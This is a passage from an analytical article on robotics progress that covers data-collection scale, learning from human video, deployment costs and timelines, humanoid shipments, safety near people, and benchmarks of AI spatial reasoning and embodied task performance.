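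If a robot needs N hours of data, H hours have already been collected and R more are collected each year, the wait is (N − H) / R years. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100,000 years is 876 million hours. Goldberg in effect sets N at 876 million, H near zero and R at 8,760. This assumes that robots need as much data as language models, that collection never speeds up, and that only recordings of robots count.

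Data collection has sped up greatly since then. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, growing by 10,000 a week, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026 the company had more than half a million hours. In July, Xiaomi (2026) described a model trained on 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers and 7,200 hours from robots in real homes. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has a million hours of first-person video of people at work, with their head and hand movements tracked, and has released a tenth of it. The largest figure comes from a promotional article, 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), which says that the data supplier Maxinsights holds 1.5 million hours.

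| Collection | Hours | Years of nonstop recording | Factor still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set in Goldberg's article | about 8,760 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Xiaomi, robots in homes | 7,200 | 0.8 | 120,000 |
| Xiaomi, hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Generalist AI, mostly worn devices | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |
| NVIDIA, filmed and tracked people | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |
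| Maxinsights, filmed people | 1,500,000 | 171 | 580 |

The gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of several hundred in little more than a year, but only if recordings of people count. With robot recordings alone, Xiaomi's 7,200 hours leave the gap about as large as Goldberg estimated.

How long the rest will take depends almost entirely on how fast collection grows. At a steady 10,000 hours a week, it would take about 1,700 years. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that language-model training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a robot dataset would grow from 1.5 million hours to 876 million in under five years. If it doubled once a year, it would take about nine years. Generalist's figures don't show which growth rate is more realistic. The company said its collection was accelerating,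 but a steady 10,000 hours a week from November to April would have been enough to take it from 270,000 hours to nearly half a million.

Cost would become a problem before that much footage was collected. An industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* said that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, 876 million hours would cost roughly 500 to 700 billion yuan, or $75 to $100 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. That is about four or five times the valuation that investors were discussing for Physical Intelligence. Prices would presumably fall at that scale, but nobody would pay for it without expecting very large profits.

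Robots may need far less data than that. GEN-1 reached 99% on several simple tasks after training on less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total. Nobody knows how much data a robot would need to do most household jobs, and reading time is an odd way to measure it. Levine's estimate compares the data itself rather than viewing time, and it implies a gap of only ten to a hundred times. Goldberg's number illustrates well how little data robotics began with, but it is almost no help in predicting when robots will have enough.

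### Learning from recordings of people

Most of the new data shows people, so its value depends on how much a robot can learn from them. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested this at Physical Intelligence in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They recorded 14 hours of people doing four chores, using a camera on the head and, in one variation, another on each wrist. Software located 17 points on each hand in three dimensions and converted their motion into the kind of movement data a robot arm produces. The researchers then trained π0.5 on an equal mix of these recordings and recordings of robots doing the most similar chore.

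Each chore included something that only the people had shown. For example, the robots had practised putting eggs into cartons, but only the people had sorted eggs by colour.

| Chore | Shown only by people | Score without human data | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
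| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

These are large gains from a few hours of video per chore. Human recordings were nearly as useful as the same amount of the robot's data for the eggs and the dresser, but the robot's data was much better for clearing a table.

The gains appeared only in models already trained on a wide variety of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety in their recordings of that type of robot. Human video didn't help at none or a quarter, but it helped a lot at three quarters or more, and adding data from other types of robot increased the benefit further. Human video extended what the robots could do, but it didn't replace the expensive robot data that Goldberg was counting.

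The study also lends some support to Brooks. The researchers found it hard to tell from video how far open a person's hand was while holding something, so they left grip out of the human data and let the model learn it from robots. Arm movements carried over from people to robots, but grip, the part of the job closest to touch, did not. O'Shei makes a similar point about NVIDIA's million hours of data, which track the hands but don't record the forces at the joints or what the fingers feel.

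Generalist AI found a way around some of this. It trained the base model of GEN-1 on data from devices worn by people, with no robot data, then added about an hour of robot data for each task. In a test of servicing robot vacuum cleaners, a model without this initial training succeeded 2% of the time, GEN-0 50% and GEN-1 99%. For folding boxes, the figures were 13%, 81% and 99%. The improvement from the untrained base to GEN-0 shows how much a robot can gain from recordings of people. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because GEN-1 also had better algorithms and was trained with reinforcement learning.

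This seems to contradict Kareer and colleagues, whose model needed varied robot data before it could learn from people. The likely explanation is that a person wearing pincers moves much as a robot with a gripper does, so the movements need less translation than those of a bare hand. That makes 500,000 hours from worn grippers more useful for training a robot than the same amount of ordinary video, and the bottom rows of the dataset table less impressive than they look.

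Generalist also found that a model's error in predicting the next movement falls predictably with more training data. It fitted the formula L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants for a given task. A larger α means that extra data reduces the error more. If α were 0.2, ten times as much data would cut the error by 37%, and closing the remaining gap from 1.5 million hours would cut it by about 72%. Xiaomi also saw errors fall steadily as it added data.

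A company can use such a formula to decide how much data to buy, but not to predict a launch date. The error measures how closely the model's movements match a person's, and a small mismatch might ruin some tasks but not others. In tests on real robots, GEN-0's best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all of the general data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Generalist also reports that the quality and variety of data matter more than the amount, so a million hours of people folding towels would be less useful than a million hours of varied housework.

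### Simulation and the video that already exists

Companies could avoid much of this recording if robots learned in simulation, where data is easy to generate. Goldberg accepts that this works for robots that fly or walk. Karcini and colleagues cite research in which four-legged robots learned to walk from minutes of simulated training and then walked in reality. Handling objects is harder, because a grip depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape where the surfaces meet. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. A program called MimicGen turned fewer than 200 demonstrations into more than 50,000 simulated ones, but any error in how the simulator models friction would affect all the simulated demonstrations.

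GEN-1.5 suggests a more modest use for simulation. The model was trained without simulated data, yet for some tasks researchers could show it a demonstration recorded in a simulator and it would then do the task on a real robot. The simulation only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned from real recordings how objects behave. Small errors in the simulated friction therefore mattered less.

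Existing video is the other tempting source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of his target, but he doesn't expect software to recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Kareer and colleagues haven't shown otherwise, because they made their own recordings and told people to keep their hands in view.

In a June 2026 paper, Karcini and colleagues argue that this conversion problem is the main obstacle in robotics. People handle objects all the time, but robots can't use most of that experience as it stands. A captioning model can describe a video of someone putting a cup on a tray, but a robot also needs to know when the hand touched the cup, how the cup moved and whether each movement brought the job closer to completion. Software then has to adapt the action to the robot's body, because a gripper can't copy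 a hand finger by finger and needs a different way to get the cup to the same place.

According to the paper, two more things are missing. World models need to predict physical consequences, such as whether a cup will slip, as well as produce convincing pictures. Robots also need to judge their results against the task, since a cup standing on a table is a success if the instruction was to put it down and a failure if it was to pick it up. With all of these in place, every success, mistake and human correction could improve the next version.

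They give no dates, and their list doesn't imply a long wait. Generalist AI has avoided part of the problem by recording new data in a form that robots can use, though this means ignoring nearly all existing video. If recording new data stays affordable, robots could become useful in many places before anyone solves the general problem.

Goldberg also wants robots to collect data while they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years. The machines combine learned models with conventional engineering, and people help when they drop a package, which happens a few times an hour. Goldberg's plan resembles Levine's flywheel, but he would start with narrow jobs and expand to similar ones. Ambi's data comes from only one kind of work, so it isn't enough to teach a robot to clear a table.

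### From a working robot to a common one

Even if touch and data turn out to be manageable, Brooks (2026) expects robots to spread slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to reach mass use, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the world economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. The fourth time scale is that of hype, which can spread within months and leads people to confuse the other three.

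Brooks's examples each span decades. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks did not take over image labelling until 2012. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo was licensed to run only about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he adds an idea of his own from forty years ago, in a field now central to drones and mobile robots, that took thirty years to start becoming practical.

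These cases show that long delays are common, but Brooks chose them himself, and some are a poor fit. He traces the operating system Unix from 1969 to Microsoft's adoption of its descendant Linux in 2012. In that time, hundreds of millions of people started using computers with other operating systems, so one product's slow progress doesn't show that people were slow to adopt the technology. It's also unclear what date to count from for robots, since a computer-controlled arm was stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, but the general models described earlier are only a few years old.

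One reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, and that what once took twenty to fifty years might now take ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everybody in his examples had also made. His warning is fair, but some technologies have spread quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and counted a hundred million weekly users within a year. Brooks's own reasoning helps explain this speed, since an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing and people already had the phones and computers to run it on.

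Household robots have to be manufactured, delivered and repaired, but robotics can still gain some of the speed of software. Physical Intelligence's October service lets customers run its models on robots they already own, and a company can send a new skill to every robot in its fleet overnight. Parts have also become cheap. In his September 2025 slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) called this a "golden age" for putting robots to work, thanks to cameras developed for smartphones, motors and batteries from electric scooters, and three-dollar processors from household appliances. Brooks expects humanoids to take more than a decade, but he is quite optimistic about robots of other shapes.

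Safety concerns will delay walking robots in particular. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized one, because it balances by driving its legs with powerful motors, and the legs can hit someone hard if it falls. Full-sized robots are much more dangerous than small ones, because a robot twice as tall in the same proportions weighs eight times as much and has twice as far to fall, so a fall releases about sixteen times the energy. In the comments on Brooks's dexterity essay, someone who appeared to speak for the makers of Digit, a walking warehouse robot, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave its fenced-off area in industrial workplaces. Brooks told readers not to expect it that soon. Wheeled robots avoid much of this danger, although he says that getting safety approval is hard for them too.

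The deployment argument is strong if "useful" means that a large share of households own a robot, but weak if it means that some customers pay for one that works. Suppose Levine is right and 10,000 American households have a working robot housekeeper in 2030. The country has roughly 130 million households, so if the number with robots doubled every year, it would reach one in ten by about 2040. If it tripled every year, it would reach that share in 2036 or 2037.

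## The case that gains come first in controlled settings

Levine and Goldberg both want robots to begin with narrow paid jobs, and even Brooks is optimistic about robots that roll instead of walking. The middle view, which builds on what they agree on, is that robots will earn money first in warehouses and other places that people can set up for robots, and in jobs where small errors do little harm, and later in homes.

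People who hold this view seldom say how much later gains will come in other settings, but a forecast by Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, fits it. Three years ago, Tan thought robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime. He now expects them in five to ten years, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). That range, 2031 to 2036, is later than the date by which Levine gives household robots even odds, but most of it falls before Brooks expects humanoids to turn a profit.

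### Fourteen tasks

The most systematic support for the middle view is a survey of robot abilities that the research group Epoch AI published on 10 February 2026. The group looked for the best robot of any shape at each of 14 tasks from industry, housework and navigation, then gave each task one of five grades based on reliability, speed, cost and transfer. It left out robots that follow a fixed script or a teleoperator's commands, which excludes most industrial robots now in use.

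| Grade in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
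| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

A production grade required commercial use with proven economic value, and a pilot grade required real use on a limited scale. The four tasks with these grades all consist of travelling or moving things from one place to another. None of the six household tasks had moved beyond the laboratory.

Epoch AI's grade for laundry was out of date within two weeks. Epoch AI had graded it lower because no robot was folding the full range of ordinary clothes commercially. On 24 February, *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) described robots that come close to doing this. They belong to a partner company, Weave, and fold customers' T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote specialists stepping in when a fold goes wrong. By Epoch AI's definitions, laundry is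 now at the pilot stage.

The grade for package sorting may also be too low. Epoch AI based it on an hour-long video of a humanoid made by Figure, which handled over 95% of packages correctly at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Epoch AI knew of no real deployment, but Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has had machines sorting packages for years. These may not do everything in Epoch AI's version of the task, which includes spreading out a plastic package to make its barcode readable.

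Laboratory results since February have been impressive, but they haven't changed the other grades. π0.7 cooked a sweet potato in an unfamiliar air fryer after coaching, and GEN-1.5 learned short tasks from one example, so Epoch AI's complaint that robots rarely demonstrate transfer is weaker than it was. Epoch's cooking task still requires a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, including the chopping, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. As of February, no general-purpose robot had made pasta.

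General AI models, which Epoch AI expected to help robots plan and keep track of a job, have also improved. In September, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the result after five rounds astonishingly good. But mistakes matter little in painting, because a misplaced brushstroke breaks nothing and the model can correct it in the next round.

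### Why homes are behind

Navigation is ahead of handling objects because small errors matter less. A robot that crosses a room 10 centimetres off course still arrives, but one that reaches 10 centimetres to the side of a glass misses it or knocks it over. Navigation also involves few of the contact forces that make handling hard to simulate.

This is why robots can already work in some very harsh places. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater robot, inspects pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres without a diver. Caterpillar and Komatsu have put thousands of driverless trucks to work in remote mines. The term "controlled settings" is a little misleading, because nobody controls the seabed, but robots there have plenty of room for small errors. Robotaxis, which Epoch AI also counts among the successes, have much less room for error.

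Warehouse picking leaves less room for error, but a company can make it easier by designing the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes goods out of storage pods and stows them in compartments. It picks up books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't manage an item. It can move only a little sideways and up or down, which is enough when everything it handles is within reach, though it would make the arm useless for clearing a table. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

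People buy new pans, change the duvet and move the sofa, and they won't want to retrain a household robot each time. Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar homes covered only part of this variation, because the chores stayed the same. Epoch AI points out that small differences within a chore may be harder for a robot to handle than a new room. A robot that can load an empty dishwasher may struggle with one that is nearly full, and dried egg takes more scrubbing than fresh egg.

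There is still a reasonable argument that homes will go first, as The Economist suggested humanoids might. A household doesn't mind if folding takes all afternoon while everyone is out. Epoch AI thinks a robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at $20,000. It estimates that a household paying a cleaner $175 a week would recover that price in about two years. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already a $10 billion market. But those machines reached homes early because they mostly navigate and don't have to handle objects, as the middle view would lead us to expect.

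Some workplaces, such as construction sites, change daily, and robots there mostly do single steps such as bricklaying or surveying. Factories are more controlled, but one view that Epoch AI describes is that manufacturers have already given the repetitive jobs to machines and the thinking to people, which leaves few jobs where better robot hands would help much. The counterargument is that cheaper, more general robots would suit small firms that can't justify a custom assembly line. If the first view is right, robots could arrive in factories on schedule but change little there.

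### Long jobs multiply small errors

The length of a job matters as well as its surroundings. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p and the errors are independent, the robot gets through the whole job without an error with probability pⁿ. For a job of 20 steps:

| Success on each step | Whole job without an error | Errors per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 100 |
| 99% | 82% | 20 |
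| 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

The last column assumes that somebody fixes each error and the robot carries on. Moving an item from a shelf to a box takes perhaps two steps, so a robot that manages each step 99% of the time will complete 98% of its picks. To complete 98% of 20-step jobs, it would need to manage each step 99.9% of the time, and to complete 99% of them it would need 99.95%, or one error in 2,000 steps. Warehouse robots may not reach that level of reliability even at simple picking.

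If a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps notices every failure and gets one independent second try, its success rate per step rises to 99.99%, and it finishes 99.8% of 20-step jobs. Retrying helps less with cooking, where Epoch AI notes that a mistake in timing can't be undone.

Errors are also easier to fix in a warehouse because somebody is nearby. Twenty errors per 100 jobs is tolerable if an employee can walk over and pick up the box. In an empty house, the robot has to wait until someone comes home or let a remote helper look into the kitchen through its cameras.

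### What robots do for pay

DYNA Robotics had the longest record of paid work with cloth when Epoch AI published its survey. At Monster Laundry, its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. In an earlier test, a DYNA robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate.

Epoch AI puts the robot's speed in that test at roughly 60% of a person's, but 850 napkins in 24 hours is one every 102 seconds. At that ratio, a person would need about a minute per napkin, so either the folds were elaborate or the comparison overstates the robot's relative speed. Either way, towels and napkins are flat, uniform and hard to damage, so folding them is about as controlled as laundry can be.

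Weave's work is more varied, and its results are more informative about general models. Moving from π0.5 to π0.6 greatly increased the share of time its robots worked without help. Physical Intelligence then included Weave's recordings in the general training of π0.6 and compared this version with one that used them only in the final, task-specific training. The version with the recordings in its general training had 42% fewer missed grasps and 50% fewer interventions. This is better evidence for Levine's flywheel than Physical Intelligence's in-house tests, because the recordings came from a business that folds for customers. But it shows only that Weave's data helped Weave's robots, and nobody has reported whether the data also improved a warehouse robot.

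Another partner, Ultra, comes close to practical impact in the strict sense. Its robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States, work that earlier automation couldn't handle because the items, soft packaging and surrounding machinery vary so much. One robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team handling the rest. If that figure is a share of time, as Weave's is, helpers were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At that rate, one helper could in theory look after more than 20 robots, but the practical number would be lower because two robots sometimes get stuck at once.

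These cases weaken Epoch AI's observation that the tasks already in commercial use are simple ones where purpose-built systems work well. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says the robotics company Telexistence also uses VLAs in production for retail tasks. General models are now doing paid work that older methods could not, but so far only in laundromats, shops and warehouses.

Amazon has by far the largest fleet, with more than a million robots, most of which have little autonomy. Many carry loads across the floor. According to The Robot Report, one type, Hercules, lifts up to 567 kilograms, and another, Titan, carries twice as much. The Robot Report also describes DeepFleet, an AI system that Amazon expects to cut the fleet's travel times by 10%. That saving may be worth more to Amazon than a few thousand very capable robots.

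Amazon is also trying more general methods. In June 2026, it showed a warehouse robot that responds to conversational instructions, according to Baltimore Star's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that by early December, an Amazon robot model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was running on 500 robots. That is a fast rollout for a new model, but it covers at most one in 2,000 of Amazon's robots.

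A controlled setting doesn't guarantee success, even for a company with Amazon's money, engineers and full control of the building. In October 2025, Greenawalt (2025) announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robot arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*. Four months later, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology would be used elsewhere.

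### What an hour of robot work costs

Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but says that long hours can make up for this. The humanoid company 1X rents its household robot, Neo, for $500 a month. If a robot at that price worked at one-fifth of human speed for 20 hours a day, it would run for 600 hours in a 30-day month and do as much as a person does in 120. The rent would come to about $4 for each hour of human work replaced.

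That leaves out the cost of the helpers. If helpers earning $20 an hour control the robot for 8% of its running time, they work 48 hours a month and cost $960, almost twice the rent. The total is then about $12 per hour of human work. At Ultra's rate of 3.6%, it would be about $8.

Some robots will also need a paid model. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced one that controls two-armed robots over the internet, at prices starting from $3 an hour. All these costs fit into one formula:

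cost per hour of human work = (R / H + a × w + m) / s

Here R is the monthly rent, H the hours the robot runs each month, a the share of that time when it needs a helper, w the helper's hourly wage, m the hourly price of the model and s the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's. The table compares a busy workplace with a home whose chores would take a person one hour a day. At one-fifth of a person's speed, the robot needs 150 hours a month to do those chores.

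| Costs included | Workplace, 600 hours a month | Home, 150 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $4 | $17 |
| Rent and helpers | $12 | $25 |
| Rent, helpers and a $3-an-hour model | $27 | $40 |

A household pays more for the robot's work in every row of the table because the robot stands idle most of the day. This is a separate reason to expect workplaces to adopt robots first, and better AI won't remove it. A household might pay anyway, since people value their evenings and a cleaner isn't cheap, but a company will usually compare the robot's cost with a worker's wage.

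Speed matters more than Epoch AI suggests in its argument about long hours. Long hours spread the rent over more work, but helper costs and hourly model fees rise with every extra hour the robot runs. At one-fifth speed and 8% help, a helper spends 24 minutes for each hour of human work the robot replaces. At 20% help, the helper would spend as much time helping as it would take to do the job in person. Doubling the robot's speed would halve every figure in the workplace column, if there were enough work to keep it busy and faster movements didn't cause more errors.

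The $500 rent is also low compared with what workplaces pay. Agility Robotics, which makes the walking warehouse robot Digit, went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its prices. According to *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026), the company has contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 robots for three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. If Digit runs 20 hours a day, every day, that is about $14 an hour, and it would need to work at about 70% of human speed to compete with a worker who costs $20 an hour. If it ran for one eight-hour shift, five days a week, the price would be $48 an hour, and a customer whose workers cost $20 an hour would lose money even if Digit worked as fast as a person.

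Black worries that a year's fee is less than the $125,000 that Agility spent on materials for each robot of the previous generation, but customers pay for three years, and the total is more than twice that amount. Agility still has to pay for assembly, repairs, software and research out of the difference. The contracts are also mostly for work that the robots have not yet done. Agility plans to send out its fifth-generation robots in the first half of 2027, to customers including the warehouse operator GXO and the farm-equipment maker AGCO. Its factory in Oregon could build 10,000 a year, ten times the number in those contracts.

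### Who buys humanoids

Sales of humanoids have grown fast, but most of these robots do not replace workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which has collected robot statistics for three decades, counted humanoids for the first time this year and found that companies sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025 (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Susanne Bieller, its secretary general, said that many went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were testing a handful or at most a few dozen in their plants.

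Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same year and now have 5 million in use, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 80 of these robots for every humanoid sold.

Counts for 2026 are much larger. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the research company Counterpoint estimated shipments at over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first three quarters combined. Nobody has an exact figure, and counts for the first half of the year differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives Counterpoint's as more than 22,000 and another firm's as 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

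The change from 7,000 to 38,000 doesn't measure growth in a single series, because the IFR leaves out consumer and military robots. But by Counterpoint's own measure, first-half shipments roughly quadrupled in a year, rising by nearly 300% from an implied total of about 5,500 robots in the first half of 2025.

Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that parks, shops and public places accounted for the large majority of the third-quarter increase in humanoid robot shipments. AgiBot, the Chinese company that leads the market, has a robot giving tea-ceremony demonstrations at a theme park in Zhuhai. A theme park is a good first customer for much the same reasons as a warehouse. The operator chooses the routine and the stage, staff are close by, and visitors may enjoy a robot's small mistakes.

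Some of this business is already profitable. Unitree, another Chinese maker, earned a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half and took in nearly 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. That is at most about $31,000 per humanoid, less than a third of what Agility charges for one year of Digit. Black reports that China shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and that the United States has put Chinese robots on an import ban list, so American customers may wait longer for cheap ones.

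Humanoid shipment counts are a poor measure of useful manual work. A humanoid that dances in a shopping centre adds as much to the total as one that collects data in a laboratory or one that packs boxes. Ultra's packing robots are left out because they are not humanoids.

### Robots near people

Many robots can work in warehouses because people stay out of the way. Vulcan, for example, operates in a zone that people don't enter. Where robots and employees share the floor, the robots tend to be slow. Amazon's Proteus, which moves loads of up to 400 kilograms around employees, travels at about 4 kilometres an hour, and the Aethon T3 robots that make deliveries in hospitals travel at under 3. Low speed makes collisions much less dangerous, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A loaded Proteus moving at 8 kilometres an hour would hit someone with four times the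 energy it has at 4. But moving slowly also raises the cost of each job.

Moving slowly is not enough to make a robot safe when it handles objects near people. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time. It would make 100 mistakes a day, or 10 if it were 99.9% reliable. In a fenced area, most of these mistakes would mean a dropped parcel, but in a care home some would involve a frail person or a cup of hot coffee.

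A robot also needs a safe response to situations it can't interpret. Proteus can stop where it is, but a walking robot would fall if it cut the power to its legs. Agility's fifth-generation Digit puts down its load and squats when it meets a safety situation it can't interpret. It also carries a tablet with an emergency-stop button. Squatting should work well on a warehouse floor, but less well on a staircase or when a robot is holding a pan of boiling water or helping someone out of a chair.

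Black argues that demand for humanoids won't grow quickly until they can do several jobs alongside workers, since customers who are willing to put up a fence can already buy cheaper machines. To show that humanoids are safe alongside workers, companies need many hours of robots working near people. By a common statistical rule of thumb, about 3 million hours without a serious injury would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per million hours. A thousand Digits running 20 hours a day would reach that total in 150 days, while a pilot with ten robots on the same schedule would take 41 years. Hours behind a fence wouldn't count, because there is nobody nearby for the robot to injure.

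## Does better physical and spatial reasoning make robots work better?

If robots fail mostly because they misunderstand the scene, they should improve about as fast as general AI models, which are improving very quickly. The longer forecasts look more plausible if robots fail mostly because they lose their grip or squeeze too hard.

The evidence so far is split. A better reasoning model helps a lot when it directs a robot step by step. Teaching better reasoning to the model that produces the movements has given much less consistent results and does little to reduce slips.

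### How well models understand a scene

*Embodied3DBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives sample questions of both kinds. In a physical one, the model sees a drawer and has to say where to pull it and in which direction. A good answer is a point on the handle and an arrow straight out from the cabinet. A point in the middle of a flat front panel would be wrong because a gripper has nothing to hold there. In a spatial one, the model gets two pictures of the same scene from different cameras and the coordinates of a spot on a banana in the first. It has to say whether that spot is visible in the second picture and, if so, where. To do this, it must work out how the scene looks from the second camera and whether anything blocks the view of the spot.

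The researchers tested 13 models on more than 21,000 questions. The models were fairly good at identifying where one object was relative to another, but much weaker at identifying where to grasp an object or what path to move it along.

*ACE-Brain-0.6* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) is the best source on the newest models. It ran several of them through seven public tests. In these tests, the model answers mostly by pointing to a place in a picture, such as the handle of a tool or an empty patch of table. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.7 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 67.3 and Gemini 4 Argon 65.6. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 60.3.

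Astra's results on one of the seven tests, RoboSpatial, show where it is still weak. It judged the relations between objects correctly 86% of the time. It scored 76% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object would fit in a given space, where guessing would score about 50%. When it had to point to a suitable free spot, it scored 53%. Some of its mistakes were near misses. When asked where to grip a mug to lift it, Astra chose a point just beside the handle. A person would understand that the answer referred to the handle, but a gripper sent to that point might miss it.

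Improving pointing seems to take fairly few resources. Wang and colleagues trained an open model with 9 billion parameters on about 1.5 million examples, and it averaged 75.4, slightly more than Astra. Its score rose by about 2.4 points each time the training set doubled. The researchers credit the variety of the examples more than their number, because doubling the data from existing sources added less than one point. That evidence is weak, though, because the version trained on new sources scored within a point of the version trained on more data from existing ones.

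*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on 1,400 questions about cluttered photographs, which contain an average of 21 objects, more than half of them partly hidden. People got 87.6% of the multiple-choice questions right and the best model got 54.9%, while guessing would score 25%. When the questions required a written answer instead, people scored 64.9% and the best model 40.9%. These gaps are out of date, because the models tested were from the generation of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

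Comparing scores across papers is risky too. A popular test called ERQA has 400 questions about scenes that a robot might face. *VLASER* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o at 47.0%, while *Embodied-R1.5* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 32.5%, even though their scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro are within a point of each other. The prompts, the scoring or the exact version of GPT-4o may have differed. Comparisons of old and new models are much more reliable when the same researchers tested both.

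### From answering to acting

*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison in November and included people. It tested seven models on 250 tasks in which they controlled a simulated robot in 27 furnished buildings. One task is to count the mugs in a home, which means visiting every room and opening a cupboard to find a hidden mug. After each new view, the model chooses an action, such as moving, turning, or opening or picking up an object, and the simulator carries it out. The strictest score requires the model to get the right result and to have seen and done everything the task called for.

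| | Average on the seven pointing tests | Right result in ROAM-Bench | Right result and all required steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.7 | 73.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 54.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| People (100 of the tasks) | no score | 84.0% | 84.0% |

These three models rank in the same order on pointing and on acting. That is some evidence that understanding pictures carries over to acting on them, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. The differences are much larger in ROAM-Bench, probably because a task takes dozens of actions and small differences in accuracy add up.

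These abilities are also changing fast. In the table, Astra succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol by the strict score, though both are OpenAI models from 2026.

That score slightly understates the models' performance. Of the 206 correct answers that failed the extra checks, 106 came from a task in which the robot had to find two landmarks and then say in which direction it had started. The models could work out the direction from the robot's recorded positions without finding the landmarks. On the simpler measure, Astra scores about 11 points below people.

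To find out why models gave wrong answers, Ran and colleagues took 139 of the tasks and gave the models better and better information.

| What the models had to work with | Correct answers, all seven models |
|---|---|
| Their original exploration | 45% |
| The same, plus views of the relevant objects, including ones they had missed | 58% |
| A full set of pictures from a well-chosen route | 65% |
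| The same pictures, plus depth readings and exact camera positions | 78% |

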